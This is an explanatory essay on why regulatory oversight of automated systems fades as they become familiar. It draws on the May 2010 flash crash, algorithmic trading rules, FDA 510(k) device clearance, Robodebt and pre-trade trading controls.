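# Oversight of automated decision systems after they stop seeming novel

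## Automated trading and the crash of May 2010

In algorithmic trading, a computer program decides at least one parameter of an order, such as its timing, price or size. Algorithmic trading spread through the share and futures markets during the 1990s and 2000s but drew little attention outside the industry until the afternoon of 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. Regulators in the United States and Europe wrote many new rules in the years after. The practice has since become ordinary, so it is a good test of whether the people responsible for safety watch automated systems because they are risky or because they are new.

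### Orders, exchanges and algorithms

An order is an instruction to buy or sell a stated quantity of something. A market order trades at the best price available at that moment. A limit order sets the worst price the trader will accept, and it stays open if nobody will trade at that price. An exchange collects orders and matches buyers with sellers. Its order book is the list of open limit orders. The spread is the gap between the highest buy price and the lowest sell price in the order book.

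A market is liquid when its order book holds enough waiting orders for someone to trade a large amount without moving the price much. If a large sell order arrives when few buyers are waiting, it uses up their orders one after another, and the price drops to whatever the next buyer has offered. This explains much of what happened on 6 May.

Only members of an exchange can send it orders, and a broker is a member that sends them for clients. Traditionally, the broker's staff handle each order. Under direct market access, the client's own computer sends orders through the broker's connection, and nobody at the broker looks at them first. A principal trading firm trades with its own money, usually by algorithm, and has no clients.

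Trading programs differ in what they decide. With an execution algorithm, a person has already decided to sell, say, a million shares, and the program splits the sale into small orders and times them. According to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, the investor only has to pick an algorithm from a drop-down menu and click "OK". Before clicking, the investor can set the time period, the largest share of total trading volume the sale may make up, and how much of the order other traders can see. A market-making algorithm keeps posting offers to buy just below the current price and offers to sell just above it, and earns the difference. High-frequency trading is a loose name for the fastest strategies, which rarely hold a position for long.

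Under MiFID II, the EU's main statute on investment markets, trading is algorithmic if a computer sets the parameters of an order with little or no human intervention. The definition excludes computers that only route orders or process trades afterwards. In 2026 ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, issued guidance on points where national supervisors had diverged, including the meaning of "algorithmic trading", according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026).

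### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

The CFTC and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares, investigated the crash. Their staffs released preliminary findings on 18 May and full findings on 30 September, which the CFTC has collected as its *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The sequence below follows their joint findings, with times in US Eastern time.

The crash began in the market for futures, which are agreements to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. The E-Mini S&P 500 is a future on the main index of large US companies, and fund managers use it to insure a portfolio against a general fall in shares. It trades on an exchange owned by CME Group, and broad moves in US share prices usually show up there first, as CME Group (2010) explained in its response to the joint findings.

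The day was already bad, with worrying news from Europe and many firms holding back. At 2:32 p.m. a fund manager started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as a partial hedge for a $75 billion portfolio. The regulators called the seller only a "large fundamental investor", but press reports widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The program kept its orders at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time, according to *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* in the trade publication FOW.

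If 20,000 contracts changed hands in the last minute, the program sells 1,800 in the next. If 100,000 changed hands, it sells 9,000. It keeps selling however low the price falls. This is reasonable in a calm market, where high volume usually means there are plenty of buyers, but on 6 May it did not mean that. High-frequency traders were among the first to buy the contracts, and they built up a net holding of about 3,300. Such firms do not want to hold much for long, and between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 contracts aggressively, FOW reports. They also traded heavily with one another. In about 14 seconds, according to the joint findings, high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. Volume rose although hardly anyone new was buying, and the program responded by selling faster.

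Meanwhile, buyers withdrew. Many firms had set their systems to stop trading after an unusually large price move, so that staff could check whether the prices were real and how much risk the firm was carrying. By 2:45 the waiting buy orders in the E-Mini were worth about $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level.

In testimony to the US Senate that May, Duffy (2010), CME Group's executive chairman, said that the last drop was 12.75 index points in about 500 milliseconds, as several participants sold 1,100 contracts. These sales, worth roughly $60 million, took more than 1% off the price of the whole index. The spread, normally a quarter of a point, widened to 6.5 points for less than a millisecond.

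At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. During the pause traders could enter, change or cancel orders, and enough of them chose to buy that when trading resumed, the price steadied and then climbed. The sell program kept running through the recovery and finished about twenty minutes after it started.

Individual shares had no such pause across all the exchanges, and their worst falls came later. As market makers pulled out, the only orders left in some shares were stub quotes, placeholder prices that a market maker posts to meet a formal duty to quote and never expects to trade at. Market orders were filled at those prices, and some shares sold for a penny. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large companies, dropped nearly 1,000 points in minutes before it recovered, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures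 in 'flash crash' probe*. By about 3:00 most prices were back near where they had been.

The trades at absurd prices still had to be dealt with. After the close, officials from the exchanges agreed to cancel any trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 at a price at least 60% away from the last one at or before 2:40. The SEC counted 286 securities with cancelled trades. Under this rule, an investor whose $40 share had sold for $15 got it back, but one whose share had sold for $17 did not. Nobody trading at 2:45 could have known which trades would be cancelled.

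### How far the sell program was to blame

CME Group objected the day after the joint findings came out. It pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the 5.7 million E-Minis traded on the day of the crash, and that the seller accounted for less than 5% of sales in the three and a half minutes before the low, when the price fell fastest. The program sold more than half of its contracts while the price was rising. Waddell & Reed described itself as one of possibly 250 investors trading the contract that day.

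The 1.3% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because daily volume counts a contract again every time one intermediary passes it to another. It is therefore a poor measure of how many people wanted to own the contracts. The size of the sale relative to the waiting buyers matters much more, and by that measure the program was very large. The 5% figure is better evidence, because other sellers did most of the selling in the final plunge. The half-second that Duffy described supports the same conclusion. But some of those sellers were unloading contracts that they had bought from the program minutes earlier, so the two accounts are more compatible than the tone of the argument suggests. The program probably used up much of the available demand, and other traders then drove the price down when few buyers were left. CME Group was also defending its own exchange and one of that exchange's customers.

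Commentators also blamed a swing in the dollar-yen exchange rate, a hedge fund's large purchase of options, and the practice of flooding exchanges with quotes to slow competitors down. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in west London, with manipulating the E-Mini, including on 6 May, by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year. So much happened within a few minutes that I doubt everyone will ever agree on how to divide the blame.

 

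Both sides did agree that nothing had broken. CME Group called the orders "legitimate and consistent with market practices" and reported that its own safeguards had worked as designed. The sell program followed its user's instructions, and a cap on the share of volume was an ordinary menu setting. The danger came from using a familiar tool in a thin market, so an inspector looking for new or faulty software on 6 May would have had no reason to stop the program.

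### How much trading is algorithmic now

The clearest official measurement of automated trading covers US futures. CFTC staff (2019) used the agency's transaction data on 30 futures contracts, from January 2013 to December 2018, to separate manual orders from automated ones. The automated share rose over the period. Livestock was the only group of contracts in which machines made less than 70% of the trades, according to Gizmodo's *The Vast Majority of All Futures Trading Is Now Automated*. Those data are eight years old, and the share has more likely risen than fallen since.

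The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes the "vast majority" of transactions in US shares and options as electronic. Electronic trades are not necessarily automated, since a person who clicks a button on a broker's website also trades electronically. The number of price quotes in listed options, also given in the release, is a better indication of automation. SEC staff put the median day at about 8.8 billion quotes in January 2017 and about 243.8 billion in March 2025. The later figure is roughly 10 million quotes per second over a normal trading day, which only programs can produce.

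The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises trading firms in the UK, describes the same trend without giving a percentage. Its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) calls algorithmic firms a major source of liquidity across many of the most actively traded markets. The FCA's *Wholesale Markets Regulatory Priorities* (2026) says algorithms should still be monitored because firms increasingly rely on automated execution and investment decisions.

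Estimates of how much trading is automated depend heavily on what one counts. ESMA studied 100 European stocks in May 2013 and found that firms identifying themselves as pure high-frequency traders accounted for 24% of the value traded. When it classified traders by behaviour, such as how quickly they cancelled or changed their orders, high-frequency trading made up as much as three quarters of all orders, according to WatersTechnology's *HFT May Account for Three Quarters of European Equity Orders*. High-frequency trading is also only one part of algorithmic trading. It seems safe to say that programs now handle most trading in the large futures and share markets, but not to give a much more exact figure.

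### Rules and proposals since 2010

Six weeks after the crash, a dozen US exchanges filed common rules for cancelling erroneous trades, which the SEC approved that September in its *Order Granting Approval of Proposed Rule Changes Relating to Clearly Erroneous Transactions* (2010). Larger projects took longer. The SEC ordered the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database of orders and trades in shares and options, in 2012, and the exchanges reported it complete in 2024. Accidents continued in the meantime. In August 2012, a faulty algorithm at the broker Knight Capital placed about $7 billion of orders by mistake, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Derivatives Markets*.

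In Europe the central text is RTS 6, the technical standard under MiFID II that sets testing, control and kill-switch duties for algorithmic trading firms. The UK kept a version when it left the EU. In much of the later activity, supervisors have checked or explained existing rules. The FCA's 2018 review coincided with a consultation by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the UK's bank supervisor, according to A-Team Insight's *FCA Highlights Good and Bad Practice Across Five Areas of Algorithmic Trading*. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) reports that the FCA wrote to the heads of principal trading firms in 2023. ESMA's 2026 briefing, which is not binding, draws on a 2022 joint exercise by EU supervisors, according to the law firm CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. In the most recent proposal, the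 FCA wants to revoke RTS 8, the UK standard on market-making agreements, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments* (2026).

| Date | Place | Event | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2010 | US | SEC approves circuit breakers for single stocks | Rule |
| September 2010 | US | SEC approves common rules for cancelling erroneous trades | Rule |
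| November 2010 | US | SEC adopts the Market Access Rule | Rule |
| November 2010 | US | SEC approves a ban on stub quotes | Rule |
| May 2012 | US | SEC approves limit up-limit down as a pilot | Rule |
| July 2012 | US | SEC adopts Rule 613, which requires the CAT | Rule |
| May 2014 | EU | EU adopts MiFID II | Rule |
| November 2015 | US | CFTC proposes Regulation AT | Proposal |
| November 2016 | US | SEC approves the plan for the CAT | Rule |
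| January 2018 | EU, UK | MiFID II and RTS 6 take effect | Rule |
| February 2018 | UK | FCA publishes its first review; PRA consults | Supervision |
| April 2019 | US | SEC makes limit up-limit down permanent | Rule |
| June 2020 | US | CFTC withdraws Regulation AT | Proposal |
| December 2020 | US | CFTC adopts Electronic Trading Risk Principles | Rule |
| December 2020 | UK | UK keeps its own RTS 6 as the Brexit transition ends | Rule |
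| 2022 | EU | Supervisors jointly examine pre-trade controls | Supervision |
| August 2023 | UK | FCA writes to principal trading firms | Supervision |
| July 2024 | US | Exchanges report the CAT fully implemented | Rule |
| August 2025 | UK | FCA publishes its second review | Supervision |
| February 2026 | EU | ESMA (2026) issues its supervisory briefing | Supervision |
| April 2026 | US | SEC asks for comments on the future of the CAT | Proposal |
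| July 2026 | UK | FCA proposes to revoke UK RTS 8 | Proposal |

### Sorting the controls by their fate

Each control has one of four labels describing what has happened to it since 2010. A control has persisted if it is in force and supervisors check it. It has weakened if it is still in force but regulators have cut it back or seldom check it. It has lapsed if it was in force but has since ended. It was never adopted if it was formally proposed but never came into force.

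The first two labels are the hard ones to tell apart, because the text of a rule does not settle which applies. RTS 6 has applied in the UK since January 2018. The FCA published a review in February 2018, sent its letter in August 2023 and published another review in August 2025. The rulebook alone would give a reader the impression of steady regulation, despite the gap of more than five years between the first review and the letter. Neither record is complete. Supervisors do a lot of their work in private, so published reviews show only the minimum amount of checking that took place.

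In 2025 the FCA found that all 10 principal trading firms it examined had adequate pre-trade controls, the automatic checks that an order must pass before it reaches the exchange. The firms were all subject to the same rule, RTS 6, yet some left parts of it, such as the outsourcing of IT, out of their assessments of their own compliance. One plausible reason is that a runaway order costs the firm its own money, while a gap in a self-assessment does not. If so, some controls would survive with very little supervision, and their survival would be weak evidence that anyone was still supervising the firms.

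Supervisory attention can also change while the rule stays the same. In its 2026 priorities, the FCA promises "less intensive attention on firms doing the right thing" and faster action where harm is greatest, so two firms with identical duties under RTS 6 can expect different amounts of scrutiny. ESMA, by contrast, drew more attention to existing duties by publishing a briefing with added guidance, without a new rule. It gave uneven supervision as its main reason, but the briefing also covers the growing use of artificial intelligence in trading algorithms, so a new development may have helped renew attention to an old subject.

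## Why scrutiny of a technology rises and falls

ESMA returned to trading algorithms in 2026, although the main European rules on them had applied since 2018. There are four common explanations for such swings in attention. Officials and the public may react to novelty, to accidents, or in proportion to the risk, or officials may supervise only as much as money and political pressure allow. All four explanations fit the burst of rules after the crash of May 2010, when the technology was unfamiliar, the accident was spectacular, the danger was real and the industry was on the defensive. The quieter years since then are a better test of which explanation is right.

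### Novelty

Much of the evidence that people fear unfamiliar risks comes from the psychologist Paul Slovic. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), he summarised studies in which people rated dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear reactors, on qualities such as how well science understood them and how many people they could kill at once. Ratings of these qualities tended to rise and fall together in two groups. A hazard rates high on the first, which Slovic called "unknown risk", when it is new, its effects are invisible or delayed, and scientists know little about it. It rates high on the second, "dread risk", when people feel they cannot control it and expect it to kill, perhaps on a large scale.

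Slovic pointed out that a train wreck with many deaths may cause little public upset beyond the victims' families, because everyone understands trains. A small accident at a nuclear plant can cause far more, because people take it as a warning of worse to come. If scrutiny works this way, it should fade as a technology becomes familiar, whether or not the technology has become safer. However, dread predicted how much people wanted strict regulation better than unfamiliarity did. Algorithmic trading was unknown to most people in 2010, but few can have dreaded it as much as nuclear power, so Slovic's work only partially supports the idea that novelty drove the rules on algorithmic trading.

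The law often treats new things more strictly too. Huber (1983), in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation*, sorted US health and safety laws by how they handled old and new hazards. Congress mostly chose standard setting for old hazards and screening for new ones. Under standard setting, a company can carry on until an agency gathers evidence of harm and tells it to change. Under screening, a company must show that its product is safe and get permission before it starts. At that time, agencies set standards for cars and for burning coal, but screened aircraft and nuclear plants.

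The burden of proof matters because evidence is expensive and often inconclusive. In 1980 the US Supreme Court ruled that the workplace safety agency had to show a "significant risk" before it could tighten its limit on benzene, an industrial chemical. By contrast, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could refuse a new food additive because nobody had proved it safe. In Huber's example, a company never applies to sell a new pesticide, even a harmless one, because the tests would cost $20 million and the pesticide would earn only $19 million. Cost also counted for more when the hazard was old. The Court upheld a limit on cotton dust that the agency estimated would still leave 15% of textile workers with a lung disease, because a stricter limit would have cost the industry too much.

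Huber disapproved of placing a heavier burden of proof on new products. He thought they were nearly always safer than the ones they replaced, and he chose examples that fit this view. The difference in the burden of proof is still real, since Congress wrote it into the statutes. But Huber doubted that psychology explained it. He argued that old technologies also cause rare catastrophes and that experts are ignorant even about hazards as old as asbestos and wood fires. In his view, Congress went easy on old hazards because cleaning them up costs visible money and angers established industries and their customers, while people who never get a new product seldom know what they have missed. Huber therefore found the pattern that the novelty explanation predicts but attributed it mainly to cost and politics. Exemptions for AI systems already in use could likewise be due to the systems' familiarity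 or to cost and politics.

### Accidents

In a 1972 essay on environmental policy, the American economist Anthony Downs described how public attention to a problem rises and falls. The blog post *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reproduces the essay at length. In his account, only experts and interest groups worry about the problem at first. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people expect a quick solution. They gradually learn what the solution would cost and how many people profit from the existing arrangement. Interest fades, usually as a newer problem emerges. In the last stage, which can last a very long time, attention returns only in short bursts.

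Downs did not think every problem went through this cycle. He thought the problems likely to do so hurt a minority, come from arrangements that benefit many people or a powerful few, and are no longer exciting to watch. Algorithmic trading fits quite well. A few investors sold at absurd prices on 6 May, many more benefit from cheap and quick trading, and there is little for the public to watch.

He also argued that agencies and programmes set up during the period of alarm almost always outlive it, so a problem that has been through the cycle gets more attention on average than one the public has never discovered. People who cite him for the idea that the public gets bored tend to leave this out. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested this claim on 2,071 changes to the organisation of the US federal government between 1933 and 1982. It recorded each time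 the government created, replaced or abolished an agency or office, and grouped the changes by subject and decade.

Most subjects had one clear peak decade of activity, though the decade varied by subject. Peters and Hogwood compared activity before and after the peak in five areas and found that it averaged 66% higher afterwards. They could not make this comparison for subjects that peaked in the 1930s or 1970s, the first and last decades of their data. After the peak, governments replaced existing bodies more often than they created new ones. In commerce, for example, replacements rose from 38% of changes in the 1930s to 76% in the 1940s. The measure is crude because merging two offices counts as activity even if neither carries out any inspections. The findings are reasonable evidence that institutions survive a loss of interest, but much weaker evidence that they keep doing their job.

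Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, found a harsher pattern in financial law, which he called the "regulatory sine curve". After a crash, the legislature passes a strong statute, agencies implement it half-heartedly and enforce it weakly, and the legislature eventually cuts it back. Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, traced the pattern back to 1720, when Parliament responded to the collapse of the South Sea Company's shares by banning companies without a royal charter. The length of the cycle varies widely. The US laws that followed the crash of 1929 went largely untouched for about half a century, while the retreat from the Dodd-Frank Act, passed in 2010 after the banking crisis of 2008, began within a few years.

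### Cost and organised opposition

Coffee and Downs agree on why scrutiny rises but differ on why it falls. Downs thought that the public loses interest. Coffee agrees, but adds that organised interests wait for this to happen so they can push for weaker rules. He draws on the economist Mancur Olson's argument that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. A bank that would save millions from a weaker rule will pay for lobbyists, while a depositor whose savings become slightly less safe will not. A crisis gives politicians a reason to organise the larger group for a while.

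Coffee thinks the imbalance is even worse when the danger is that one firm's failure will bring down others. Pension funds and unions usually speak for investors, but on this subject they may side with the banks, because tighter rules can mean less lending and fewer jobs. Part of Dodd-Frank required regulators to restrict pay schemes that reward bankers for taking risks. They drafted elaborate rules but had adopted none by 2018.

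The best evidence for Coffee's argument is his comparison with Europe. European governments acted more slowly than the United States after 2008 and perhaps did less, but by 2018 they had undone far less of what they did. Boredom alone doesn't easily explain the difference, since there is no obvious reason Europeans would stay interested in bank capital longer than Americans. Coffee suggests that lobbyists may find it harder to get EU rules passed or repealed because no single election can give one party control of EU policy. A comparison of two places can't establish whether this explanation is right.

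The cost explanation is hard to separate from the novelty explanation, because a technology gains defenders as it ages. A new trading method has few users, but twenty years later brokers, exchanges and pension funds depend on it and would all have to pay for a stricter rule. One way to tell the two explanations apart is to look at which controls disappear. Supervisors should lose interest in all controls at about the same rate if familiarity is the cause, whereas if cost is the cause, expensive controls should go first and those that protect a firm's own money should last longest.

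### Learning that the risk is lower

Scrutiny can also fall for a good reason. Legislators write rules hurriedly after a crisis, with little information, so some will be excessive. Coffee accepts this, though he regrets most of the retreat from such rules. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after accounting scandals at large US companies, led to audits of internal controls that proved too expensive for small companies, and regulators and Congress soon relaxed the requirement. Dodd-Frank put banks with more than $50 billion of assets under the closest supervision. Coffee thinks that threshold was probably too low and that its replacement, $250 billion, may be too high.

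A falling number of inspections is therefore not evidence of neglect by itself. What matters is whether anyone measured the risk before cutting back, and what they found. Each of the four explanations makes further predictions about a technology that has become ordinary:

| Explanation | When scrutiny should rise | What should happen in quiet years | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
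| Novelty | On arrival, or after a change large enough to look new | It falls, even if use is growing | Close checks on old, unchanged systems; few checks on strange new ones |
| Accidents | After a dramatic failure, however old the system | Interest falls, but agencies and rules remain | Steady checking without failures; a notorious failure that changes nothing |
| Risk | When expected harm grows | It falls only if expected harm falls | Cuts that nobody based on evidence about harm |
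| Cost and opposition | When public anger briefly outweighs lobbying | Expensive controls go first | Expensive rules that survive determined opposition |

### Safer orders and more harm

The risk explanation depends on what "risk" means. Engineers and economists usually mean the probability of a harmful event multiplied by its size. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, set out to explain why the public often reacts strongly to events that score low on this measure. The opposite mistake is also possible, and it is easy to make with a technology that is improving. For an automated system:

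expected harm = volume × failure rate × loss per failure

Suppose, with invented numbers, that trading programs send 1 million orders a day, one order in a million goes badly wrong, and each failure costs $10,000. The expected harm is $10,000 a day. Some years later the programs are ten times as reliable, with one failure in 10 million orders, but they send 30 million orders a day. That makes an average of three failures a day, and if each still costs $10,000, the expected harm is $30,000 a day. Total expected harm has tripled even though the expected loss per order has fallen from one cent to a tenth of a cent.

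Thirtyfold growth is not far-fetched, since the SEC's count of daily options quotes rose almost as much between 2017 and 2025.

A spot check would be misleading here. An inspector who looked at a million orders would find no failures about 37% of the time in the early period and about 90% of the time in the later one. The people closest to the system would have good reason to say that it had become safer, and they would be right about each individual order. On these numbers, they could justify checking a smaller share of the orders, but not reducing the total effort to prevent harm.

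The loss per failure may also change. If a better circuit breaker cut it by two thirds, the expected harm would return to $10,000. But the loss can grow when many firms run similar programs, because one program's mistake can set off the others. The formula doesn't account for this, since it treats each failure as a separate event with a typical loss. On 6 May the harm came from programs reacting to one another, and measuring how often single orders go wrong would not have revealed it.

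### How organisations stop noticing

The four explanations are mostly about what governments and voters choose to look at. People inside an organisation can also lose sight of a danger without anyone deciding to pay it less attention, and researchers have described two ways this happens.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called one reason that scrutiny falls the normalisation of deviance. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she studied how engineers and managers at NASA and its contractor came to accept damage to the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets. Hot gas was never supposed to reach the rings, but after the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, engineers found that it had eroded one. They investigated, concluded that the ring had enough material to spare, and accepted the risk. When later flights had similar damage, they compared it with what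 they had already accepted, and each safe landing seemed to confirm their judgement. In January 1986, a joint failed on a cold morning and the shuttle Challenger broke up, killing all seven people aboard.

Vaughan found that engineers had repeatedly reviewed the space shuttle's booster joints before the Challenger disaster, following NASA's procedures, but had come to accept results they would once have rejected. She rejected the popular story that managers broke the rules to keep to a schedule. Counting inspections is therefore not enough to measure oversight, because a control can appear to persist while the people applying it relax their standards.

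Automation complacency occurs when a person watching a machine that usually works stops checking it closely and so misses its failures. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested this in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). They had 24 volunteers do three flight tasks at once on a computer. The volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand, while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. When the system missed a fault, the volunteer was supposed to catch it.

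For some volunteers, the system caught a constant share of faults, either about 88% or about 56%. For others, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. Volunteers with the constant system caught roughly a third of the faults it missed, while those with the changing system caught roughly four fifths. When people had only the gauges to watch, they caught nearly all of the missed faults. Competing work therefore seems to be an important part of the problem, which makes the result more relevant to a trading desk, where staff rarely have only one program to watch. The volunteers were not professionals, but a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found the same lapses among experts and concluded that simple practice does not prevent them.

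The missed faults in this experiment occurred several times every half hour. In the trading example, failures become rarer as reliability improves, so the staff get even less practice at catching them.

### Medical devices that resemble older ones

The US system for approving medical devices is a useful test because the law makes review depend partly on how new a device is. The FDA puts devices in three classes by risk, with tongue depressors in the lowest, powered wheelchairs in the middle and implanted pacemakers in the highest. A high-risk device normally needs premarket approval, for which the manufacturer must run a clinical trial. A medium-risk device usually goes through a process called 510(k), after a section of the statute. Its manufacturer has to show only that it is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market, known as the predicate, and laboratory tests are often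 enough. Both routes are forms of novelty-triggered review, which a rule requires only when a system is new or has substantially changed.

A new device can be cleared because it resembles an earlier one, called its predicate, which may itself have been cleared the same way. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Zargar and Carr that traced 97% of the surgical meshes cleared between 2013 and 2015 back to six devices from before 1976. Comparing each device with the last one is uncomfortably similar to what the shuttle engineers did, although here the law provides for it.

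The obvious prediction is that devices with the lighter review fail more often, and several earlier studies reported exactly that. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, found the reverse. They followed every device that the FDA cleared or approved between 2008 and 2017, to the end of 2019:

| | 510(k) | Premarket approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
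| Recalled at least once | 3,012 (10.7%) | 84 (27.1%) |
| Recalled for the most serious class of danger | 216 (0.8%) | 16 (5.2%) |

After allowing for time on the market, the fully reviewed devices had 2.7 times the risk of recall and 7.3 times the risk of the most serious kind of recall. Earlier researchers had mostly started from lists of recalled devices, most of which had gone through 510(k) because nearly every device takes that route. More recent figures from Dhawan and colleagues are similar. The FDA cleared 48,376 devices through 510(k) between 2008 and 2023, and 5,355 of them (11.1%) were recalled.

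None of this shows that lighter review is safer. Pacemakers are inherently more dangerous than wheelchairs, and Dubin and colleagues note that high-risk devices also get more monitoring after approval, so recall rates partly reflect how closely devices are monitored. The table also follows the same arithmetic as the trading example. The 510(k) devices had a much lower rate of the most serious recalls, but there were so many that they accounted for 216 of the 232 devices involved.

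*Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* compared new devices by the predicates (earlier devices) they cited. According to the trade publication MedTech Dive, devices that cited older predicates were less likely to be recalled. This fits the learning explanation, and age itself does not seem to be the problem. Devices that cited predicates with three or more ongoing recalls were 81.2% more likely than average to be recalled.

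The law does little to make manufacturers apply the lessons of recalls. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) explains that a device under the most serious kind of recall can still serve as a predicate. The study started with 156 devices under such recalls between 2017 and 2021. Fierce Biotech's *A loophole in the FDA 510(k) clearance program grows family trees* reports that the researchers could trace the predicates of 127, and that 56 of those, or 44%, had a predicate with a serious recall of its own. Devices with such a predicate had 6.4 times the risk of a serious recall, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *2 studies note potential flaws in FDA device approvals*. The 44% describes only recalled devices, and the share among all cleared devices could be much lower.

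The novelty explanation fits some of this well. Most review happens before a device enters the market, and a manufacturer avoids the stricter kind by showing that its product is not new. But the FDA classifies devices by risk, so a pacemaker faces a stricter test than a wheelchair even though both have existed for decades. AI-enabled devices fit the explanation even less well. They are among the newest products in medicine, yet nearly all of them were cleared through 510(k), which does not require testing on patients beforehand, according to *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. A device can legally count as old because it does the same job as an older one, even if the technology inside it is unfamiliar.

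Cost and workload better explain why 510(k) survived. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, recommended phasing it out. The FDA was clearing about 2,800 devices a year through 510(k) and approving about 31 through the stricter route. Clinical trials for even a fraction of the 2,800 would have been very expensive for manufacturers and a huge amount of work for the agency. Stricter tests before approval would also have missed some problems. More than a third of the high-risk treatment devices approved during one decade went on to have serious recalls, and very little in the evidence before approval indicated which ones would, according to RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*. This supports monitoring devices after they go on sale, when they are no longer new.

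### Robodebt

In Australia, the welfare agency Centrelink had compared its records with tax data since the early 1990s. A mismatch meant that someone might have earned more than they had declared and been overpaid. Staff picked out the most likely cases, about 20,000 a year, and could ask employers for payslips before deciding whether the person owed anything.

From 2016 the government automated most of this work in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The computer sent a letter asking the person to explain the mismatch online. If they did not reply, or could not find payslips that were sometimes years old, the system could take their annual income figure from tax office records, divide it evenly across 26 fortnights and calculate a debt. At its height the scheme started about 20,000 reviews a week, roughly fifty times the old rate.

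Averaging income over the year gives wrong results for anyone whose income is uneven. Take a woman who earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. She earns nothing while on benefits, but her average over the year is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system flags her as having hidden earnings. Under the old arrangement, an employee with her payslips could have seen the mistake in minutes. The scheme removed that check and left her to prove that she owed nothing. The volume and the failure rate therefore both rose, which is worse than the trading example, where reliability improved.

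In a 2019 court case, the government accepted that it could not lawfully base a debt on averaging alone. In 2021 a federal judge put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people. A royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned about averaging in 2014, before the scheme began, and that the proposal to the cabinet had not mentioned the problem.

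Familiarity may partly explain the lack of scrutiny. Officials had used data matching for 25 years, and describing the scheme as an improvement to an existing process made it easier to avoid asking whether it needed a new law. But the automated scheme was new in 2016, when a simple novelty explanation would predict close scrutiny. Complacency in Parasuraman's sense, where people monitoring a machine stop paying attention, does not fit either, because the government had deliberately removed the people who did the monitoring.

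The accident explanation fits the early events better. Complaints filled the newspapers within months of the scheme's expansion, and the national ombudsman and a Senate committee both investigated in 2017. Yet the government kept using averaging until late 2019, despite nearly three years of public attention. The most convincing reason it continued is money. The government had counted on savings of more than A$1 billion, and the people paying were scattered, often poor and badly placed to organise, much like the large groups in Olson's theory. The organised interest on the other side was the government itself rather than an industry lobby.

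## Limits checked before an order is sent

Robodebt removed the employee who might have caught a mistake before a letter went out. Trading firms had also stopped having people check most orders, since nobody can read orders as fast as a program sends them. US and European rules require firms to use pre-trade controls instead. Most of these controls compare an order with a preset limit and reject any order that exceeds it.

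### One order through the checks

ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) lists five pre-trade controls that RTS 6 requires for each instrument a firm trades by algorithm. They limit an order's price, value and volume, the number of messages, and how often a strategy can repeat. Brokers also check the client's credit.

Suppose a fund wants to buy 100,000 shares trading at €20. Its execution algorithm splits the purchase into 200 orders of 500 shares, each worth €10,000. Traders call the large order the parent order and the small ones child orders.

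A price collar rejects any order priced too far from the market. If the last trade was at €20, a 3% collar lets the program bid between €19.40 and €20.60, so an order at €200 with a misplaced decimal point is rejected. How well a collar works depends heavily on its reference price. A collar around the last trade moves down with the market in a crash, so a program that sells slightly lower each time may never hit it. A collar around the morning's price would stop that program, but it would also block sensible orders after real news.

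The system then compares the order with a maximum value, say €50,000, and a maximum volume, say 2,000 shares. The two limits catch different mistakes. An order for 500,000 shares at 10 cents each is worth €50,000, so only the volume limit would stop it. The value limit catches orders for expensive shares, such as 2,000 shares at €600 each, which would cost €1.2 million without exceeding the volume limit.

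These checks can miss an error when an order is split. If someone at the fund types 100 million shares instead of 100,000, the algorithm can send 200,000 child orders of 500 shares, each within the limits. ESMA therefore expects firms to check the parent order too, and to keep a running total of the child orders so that a program stuck in a loop cannot buy more than the parent order called for.

A credit limit covers everything the client has done so far. If the broker allows the fund €5 million and the fund has already used €4.2 million, 80 more child orders will pass and the 81st will fail. A firm trading its own money can cap its capital or its position in the same way. A credit limit is harder to build than a price collar because the system needs an up-to-date total across every program and exchange the client uses.

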